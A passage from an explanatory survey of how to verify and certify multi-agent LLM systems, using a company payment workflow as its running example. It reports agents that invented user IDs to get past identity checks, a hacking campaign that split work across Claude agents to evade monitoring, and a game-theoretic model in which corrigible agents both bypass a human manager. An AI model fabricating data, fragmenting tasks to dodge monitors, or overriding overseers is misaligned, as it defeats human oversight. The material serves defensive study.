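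These probabilities describe the language model, prompts and tasks that produced the records. The company would have to estimate them again after changing the payer's model. They are least useful against an attacker, because a supplier that knows which message triggers the fault can send it every time.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) uses a third representation, in which the same input always produces the same output. This simplification helps with questions of timing. In Khan's example, one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. The payer could make a similar mistake if the company corrected a supplier's account number while the payer was preparing a payment.

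Locking the record while the agent works prevents this, but other agents may have to wait a long time. In Khan's tests, locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another method lets agents work without locks, checks before saving whether anything they read has changed, and makes them start again if it has. This added about 8% on one set of tasks. Khan acknowledges that treating language models as deterministic is a substantial assumption. The assumption fits systems that record a model's outputs and replay them, but not ordinary use, where the same prompt can produce different answers.

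### Checking messages as they pass

A company can also check messages and actions while the agents work, without a model of the whole protocol. A run-time monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking the step that would break it. It can't enforce a liveness property, such as "every request is eventually answered", because an answer could always still come later. The company has to replace the liveness property with a deadline. For example, the harness could alert a person if a request has gone two days without an answer.

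Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed such checks for agents that negotiate over A2A. A program between the agents checks each message against a fixed format and a set of rules. For example, offers must carry the next turn number, nobody may change the deadline, and bids in a sealed auction must stay hidden until it closes. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to its sender. If a message is only suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, the program delivers it with a warning. Albayaydh and Zhao describe this as much lighter than full model checking, since it examines the messages in one negotiation and proves nothing about other possible negotiations.

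The experiment tested two Llama models in 30 negotiations per condition. In each negotiation, two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different one more. Splitting both goods evenly achieved 75% of the best joint value. With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement, with or without the checks. The checks hardly changed the average result, which went from 76% to 78% of the best value for the smaller model and from 84% to 83% for the larger one. They made the smaller model's results more consistent. The larger model's results also varied slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance.

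Their auction experiment shows that a well-formed message can still be false. The highest of three bidders won but paid only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the item was worth to the bidder. Llama 4 Scout did this in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did it once, and its other winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. Every bid had the right format, and the checking program could not compare a bid with the bidder's private value. The deviations did no harm here, because any bid above the runner-up's 65 won at the same price. A supplier's agent that gives a false stock level in a valid message could do harm.

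Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions by agents that handled customers' transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When they couldn't get past an identity check, they invented user IDs and tried again. The study tested only two open models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

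A monitor may do better if it helps the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, another system in the survey, restricts what the language model can generate, so the agent makes a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and its score for useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### What a coalition of agents can force

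Model checking becomes harder as the group grows. A group of ten agents, each with ten possible states, has up to ten billion joint states. Separate proofs about the agents don't automatically combine into a proof about the group.

Some questions about groups also need a richer logic. The company may want to know whether an attacker who controlled both the planner and the payer could bring about an unapproved payment whatever the other agents did. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this ability as ⟨⟨planner, payer⟩⟩ F(paid and not approved). The engineer then tries to prove that the two agents lack this ability. This is weaker than proving that unapproved payments never happen, because the two might still succeed if another agent made a mistake.

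If every agent can see the whole state, the time needed to check a property in basic ATL grows manageably with the size of the model. But no algorithm can settle every case when agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. Dantas and colleagues point out that language-model agents can't see one another's reasoning, which puts them in the second situation. They found that neither of the two multi-agent verification studies in their main sample used ATL.

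The company can partly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the attacking coalition sees everything. If the coalition can't force an unapproved payment with full information, it can't do so with less. This assumption doesn't work for checking abilities the company wants its agents to have, such as whether the planner and the payer can complete an order without seeing the checker's notes.

### From the model to the running system

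A proof can fail to protect the company if the formula doesn't express what the company meant. In a test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations were grammatically valid, but only 25% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34% of the time. These models are old, so current ones may do better. Such errors are hard to notice because the model checker reports no violation. An engineer can look for them by deliberately breaking the model of the protocol, for example by removing the approval step. If TLC still finds no counterexample, the formula is wrong.

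The software may also differ from its formal model. Khan proved that the code of three programs that manage agents' shared data follows their formal models, assuming that the underlying lock mechanism works correctly. One of these programs prevents outdated information from affecting results only if every agent operation writes to the shared data. No comparable proof exists for the language model's own decisions, so engineers have to restrict what the language model can do or test how it behaves.

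Formal methods are better suited to design than to the other three sources of failure. An engineer can completely describe the protocol's lock order, placement of checks and rule for ending a task, and can change them if the model checker finds a fault.

Formal methods can catch some configuration faults if the model includes the actual settings. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a tool that checks diagrams of agents' workflows, found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and that 55% broke a rule requiring a person's approval. A company could repeat such a check whenever an administrator changes a permission. But the property "payments above the configured limit need approval" still holds with the mistyped limit of 50,000 euros, so the engineer has to write the intended limit of 5,000 into the property itself.

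A formal model accounts for the effects of training only through its assumptions about how the agents behave. If the checker learned to agree with confident statements and approves a false invoice, the payment still satisfies G(paid → approved). The engineer could add the assumption "the checker approves only genuine invoices" to the model, and a proof might then show that the company pays only genuine ones. But model checking provides no evidence for that assumption, so it has to be tested separately.

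Model checking can likewise miss interaction faults, because the model contains only the effects that the engineer thought to include. In the example of the false confirmation of a supplier's bank details, if the model records only the number of confirmations, the payment satisfies a rule that requires two. If the model also records where each confirmation came from, TLC can find the sequence of steps in which both trace back to the same guess, and the engineer can change the protocol to require two original sources. The proof would then guarantee two original sources, but both could still be wrong about the account.

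## Why safe agents do not add up to a safe system

A property that a company has tested or proved for each of its agents may not hold for the whole group. Some guarantees carry over in a weaker form. If each of four agents can spend at most $1,000 a day, for example, the group can spend at most $4,000. Other guarantees no longer hold once the agents work together.

### Two harmless abilities and a forbidden result

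Suppose the researcher in the purchasing system can add accounts to the supplier register but can't send money. The payer can send money, but only to accounts in the register. Neither agent can pay a stranger on its own, but the researcher can register the stranger's account and the payer can then pay it.

Spera (2026) proved a general version of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The paper defines a capability as anything a system can do or obtain, and a rule as a statement of which capabilities produce another. A joint requirement is a rule that needs two or more capabilities at once.

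The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything A can lead to. To compute it, we start with A, add the results of every rule whose requirements are present, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities: adding an account to the register (a), paying registered accounts (b), and paying a stranger (f), which is forbidden. The only rule is that a and b together produce f, so a set containing just a or just b is safe, but a set containing both is not.

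1. cl({a}) = {a}, because the rule also needs b. The researcher is safe.
2. cl({b}) = {b}, because the rule also needs a. The payer is safe.
3. cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, which contains f. The pair is unsafe.

The proof depends on having rules that require several capabilities together. If every rule needed just one capability, any forbidden result the agents reached together would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. An agent with that capability could reach the result alone, so it would not have been safe.

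Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security engineers already knew of the effect. Accountants rely on it when they let one employee add suppliers and another pay them. In practice, the theorem means that testing agents separately can't guarantee a safe group if joint requirements exist.

The theorem doesn't show how often agents have a dangerous combination of capabilities, or whether they would use it. Spera found joint requirements, the theorem's condition, in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks from two public benchmarks. But most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

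Spera also writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", which goes too far. The company could change the payer to pay a new account only after an employee has phoned the supplier, and the rule would then no longer apply. But an engineer would make this change only after noticing what the researcher can do, so someone still has to examine the agents together.

If the company knows all the rules, a program can quickly check a particular group by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing the closure. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take much longer. For example, if a forbidden result has 20 requirements and each can be met in two ways, there are over a million smallest combinations. Spera classifies even checking whether a given combination is a smallest one as computationally hard. This seems to be a mistake, since the check takes only one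 closure calculation for the combination and one more for each capability removed from it. In practice, writing down the rules is the greater difficulty, because an unsafe group looks safe if the engineer forgets the rule that makes it dangerous.

Attackers have exploited a similar gap in safety checks. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks for other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the divided work.

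### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5, because the person will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to wait.

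Waiting is worth less if the person makes mistakes. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) works out when an agent still prefers to wait. The paper assumes that the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses β for how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). When σ and β are both 1, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

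They then added a second agent. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1 listed first.

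| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both launching is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents have bypassed the manager, and both expect less profit than if they had waited.

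Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. An agent can lose by waiting only because the manager doesn't always choose the best option.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it can't affect the first agent's choice. This result holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from additivity can break it. For example, an agent that expects a value of 0.4 from its action would wait. If acting alongside the other agent adds a bonus of 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55, and the agent acts.

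The agents in the advertising example are only just corrigible, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, but the failure also occurs in less borderline cases. By the same formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium once each expects to gain more than 0.3 from its own campaign and to lose as much from the other's.

The model also assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs, choose simultaneously, can't communicate and can each override the manager. If the harness blocks every launch that the manager hasn't approved, the agents lose the override that causes the problem. Nobody tested the model on language models, which may not reason the way it assumes.

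In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues used an example of two rival nations whose agents respond to a cyber crisis. Each nation gets 6 if both agents wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. So each agent would wait if it were sure the other would, but act if it expected the other to act. Credible communication could solve this problem, but it wouldn't be enough in the advertising example, where agent 1 gains by launching even if it is certain that agent 2 will wait.

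### The arithmetic of failing together

You can't tell how often a group of agents fails just from how often each agent fails. Suppose a company uses three agents to check payments and blocks a payment if any of them objects. Each agent misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad payments, so 10 out of 10,000 go through. If they always miss the same ones, 1,000 go through.

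Even if only half of each checker's misses come from a shared weakness, 5% of bad payments get past all three, about 50 times the rate if their mistakes were independent. Almost all of these payments get through because of the shared weakness, so a fourth checker with the same weakness would barely lower the rate.

The effect is different when every step has to succeed. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, all five succeed in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of runs. If they are not independent, the success rate can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% when no two steps ever fail in the same run, because the five 5% failure rates then add up to 25%, and 95% when the steps always fail together.

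Assuming independence is fairly harmless for these five steps, and positive correlation would make the true result better than the estimate. For redundant checkers, the same assumption could make the estimated risk a hundred times too low.

Without assuming that steps fail independently, we can't guarantee a useful level of reliability for a system with many steps or unreliable ones. If 20 steps are each 95% reliable, the whole system is about 36% reliable when failures are independent, but the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is zero. The minimum is also zero for four steps at 75%, where independence would give about 32%.

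### Certifying a system without assuming independence

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, developed a way to guarantee more than this minimum by measuring how often agents succeed together. They begin by giving each agent a contract, which has four parts:

- **Preconditions:** what must be true before the agent starts, such as an approved order for the payer.
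- **Invariants:** what must stay true while it works, such as the order total matching the invoice.
- **Governance policies:** limits on its authority, such as a maximum payment.
- **Recovery steps:** what it should do after breaking a minor rule.

A contract's invariants and policies can be hard or soft. Violating a hard one even once breaks the contract, but an agent can violate a soft one and still keep the contract if it recovers within a set number of steps. An agent's reliability is the probability that it keeps its contract.

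The first version of the framework multiplied together the agents' reliabilities and the probability of a valid handoff to get a minimum reliability for the whole system. This assumes that after a valid handoff, the planner's chance of success is the same whether or not the researcher succeeded.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent worked on each task and then handed it to a second. The researchers scored the tasks with ordinary code because a grading model could have introduced a shared bias. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, while the second agent's model varied.

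| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| A smaller Mistral model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Google's Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. This share was 74% when the second agent used the smaller Mistral model and 79% when it used Gemma. The share for the smaller Mistral model is lower partly because that model also failed on many tasks that the first agent got right. On measures that adjust for this, using a different model clearly weakened the correlation between the agents' failures, but choosing one from a different vendor did not consistently weaken it further.

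This supports Anderson's advice to choose a monitor from another model family, but less strongly than one might expect. Even with Gemma, the agents failed together more than twice as often as independent agents would. Some of the tasks were probably hard for any small model. The experiment also used only one model in each condition, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general.

Some of the correlation may also come from the handoff, since the second agent may fail because it received bad work. In a smaller run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the published figures imply that it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and that the second agent failed on all 33. But handoffs can't explain all of the correlation, because two agents on the same model still shared 83–85% of their failures when neither saw the other's output.

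The new certificate uses such measurements instead of assuming independence. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The first agent then succeeds while the second fails on 13.5% of tasks, and succeeds while the third fails on 13.5%. These two sets of tasks may overlap, so subtracting both from 60% leaves at least 33% on which all three succeed. Without the figures for pairs, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

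For larger groups, a computer finds the pattern of successes and failures that fits the measurements and has the fewest complete successes. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. To allow for chance in the data, the program uses a range for each measured rate, wide enough that all the ranges contain the true rates with at least 95% probability.

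Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to four agents on 717 tasks. Using data on single agents and pairs, they could certify that all four agents would succeed on at least 25% of the tasks. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41%. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks, and because the researchers had observed this directly, a simple count would have supported a minimum of about 50%. The method is therefore most useful when a company has tested parts of a system together but hasn't yet run the whole system.

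A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of how the failures are related. In simulations where the chosen model was subtly wrong, the success rate it gave as a safe minimum was higher than the true rate in 198 of 200 trials with 2,000 tasks each. More data made this worse because the estimate converged on the wrong value. The linear program's minimum did not exceed the true rate in any trial.

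A company may also want to stop testing as soon as the results look good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The paper handles this with an imaginary bet. The company starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each run succeeding, at odds that would be fair if the system only just met the required success rate. If the system never exceeds that rate, the stake doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once it reaches 20, the company can issue the certificate. The statistical claim is about the evidence collected up to that point, so in a test the software correctly kept a certificate in force through 340 later failures in a row. The company would need a separate alarm to detect a system that gets worse.

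All these certificates apply only to the models, arrangement and mix of tasks that the company tested, and not to a deliberate attack.

### Agreement when some agents are faulty

A group may also need to agree on a decision even though some of its members are faulty. In the worst case, called a Byzantine fault, an agent can do anything, including telling different agents different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that n agents can guarantee agreement despite f such faults only if n is at least 3f + 1, when messages are unsigned and agents therefore can't prove to others what they were told. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates this result for a network in which every agent can message every other.

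Four agents can tolerate one faulty agent, but three can't. In a group of three, suppose a planner tells a payer and a checker either "pay" or "hold", and the two then compare what they heard. Honest agents must reach the same decision, and they must follow the planner if it is honest.

1. The planner is honest and tells both to pay, but a faulty checker claims to have heard "hold". The payer must decide to pay.
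2. The planner is honest and tells both to hold, but a faulty payer claims to have heard "pay". The checker must decide to hold.
3. The planner is faulty and tells the payer to pay and the checker to hold. Both report honestly what they heard.

In the third case, the payer receives the same messages as in the first, so it pays. The checker receives the same messages as in the second, so it holds. The two honest agents disagree, and no cleverer rule would help because they can't tell the cases apart. If the planner had signed its messages, the payer and the checker could have shown each other the contradiction.

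Shared models make it hard to choose a safe value for f, the number of faulty agents the system is designed to tolerate. Seven agents can tolerate two faults, but if three of them run on the same model, one malicious web page could make all three fail at once. To withstand the failure of any one model, each model must run fewer than a third of the agents, which requires at least four models. Even four may not be enough if different models fail together.

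The theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents following a prompt may not carry it out. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, and they had 50 rounds to settle on one that a member had started with. With no faulty agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded 67% of the time and the smaller one 16%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (47% compared with 33%).

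Mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate at reaching agreement from 75% to 59%, although there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues added faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones, even one did serious damage. The groups mostly failed to finish and rarely settled on a bad result. This happened even though the faulty agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, as the planner did in the third case.

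*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It reported that groups of seven language-model agents could work well with six malicious members, far beyond the classical limit. But most of these "malicious" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini. In the fully connected group, the seven agents' first answers to the maths questions were right 63% of the time on average, so even if the strong agent was always right, the weaker ones were right more than half the time.

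The tasks also differed. An agent can work out the answer to a maths question for itself, while the theorem covers decisions for which agents have only one another's messages. The experiment shows that a capable agent can sometimes resist weaker ones or correct them, but not that a group can withstand six agents that persistently lie. It also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly.

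Zheng and colleagues also designed a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the method assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. The objection applies when agents state their own confidence, but another version of the method estimates it from the model's internal activity. That version found the right answer in every test with six faulty agents. However, a company would need access to the internals of every agent's model to use it, which a supplier is unlikely to allow.

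A simpler remedy is to have ordinary software remove extreme proposals. Anand and Pappas tested this with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model, again choosing a number from 0 to 50. The software discards the f lowest and f highest proposals before each honest agent sees the rest, where f is the largest number of faulty agents expected. With two faulty agents, well within the classical limit, groups without the filter agreed in one of ten runs at the standard setting, and groups with it agreed in all ten. The filter also worked when the researchers set f to 6 but only 0, 2 or 4 agents were faulty.

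The faulty agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, and they didn't know the filter was there. An attacker could instead make proposals within the honest agents' range. The filter also works only on proposals that can be put in order. It could help several agents agree on a reasonable price for gloves, but the middle value of several bank account numbers is meaningless.
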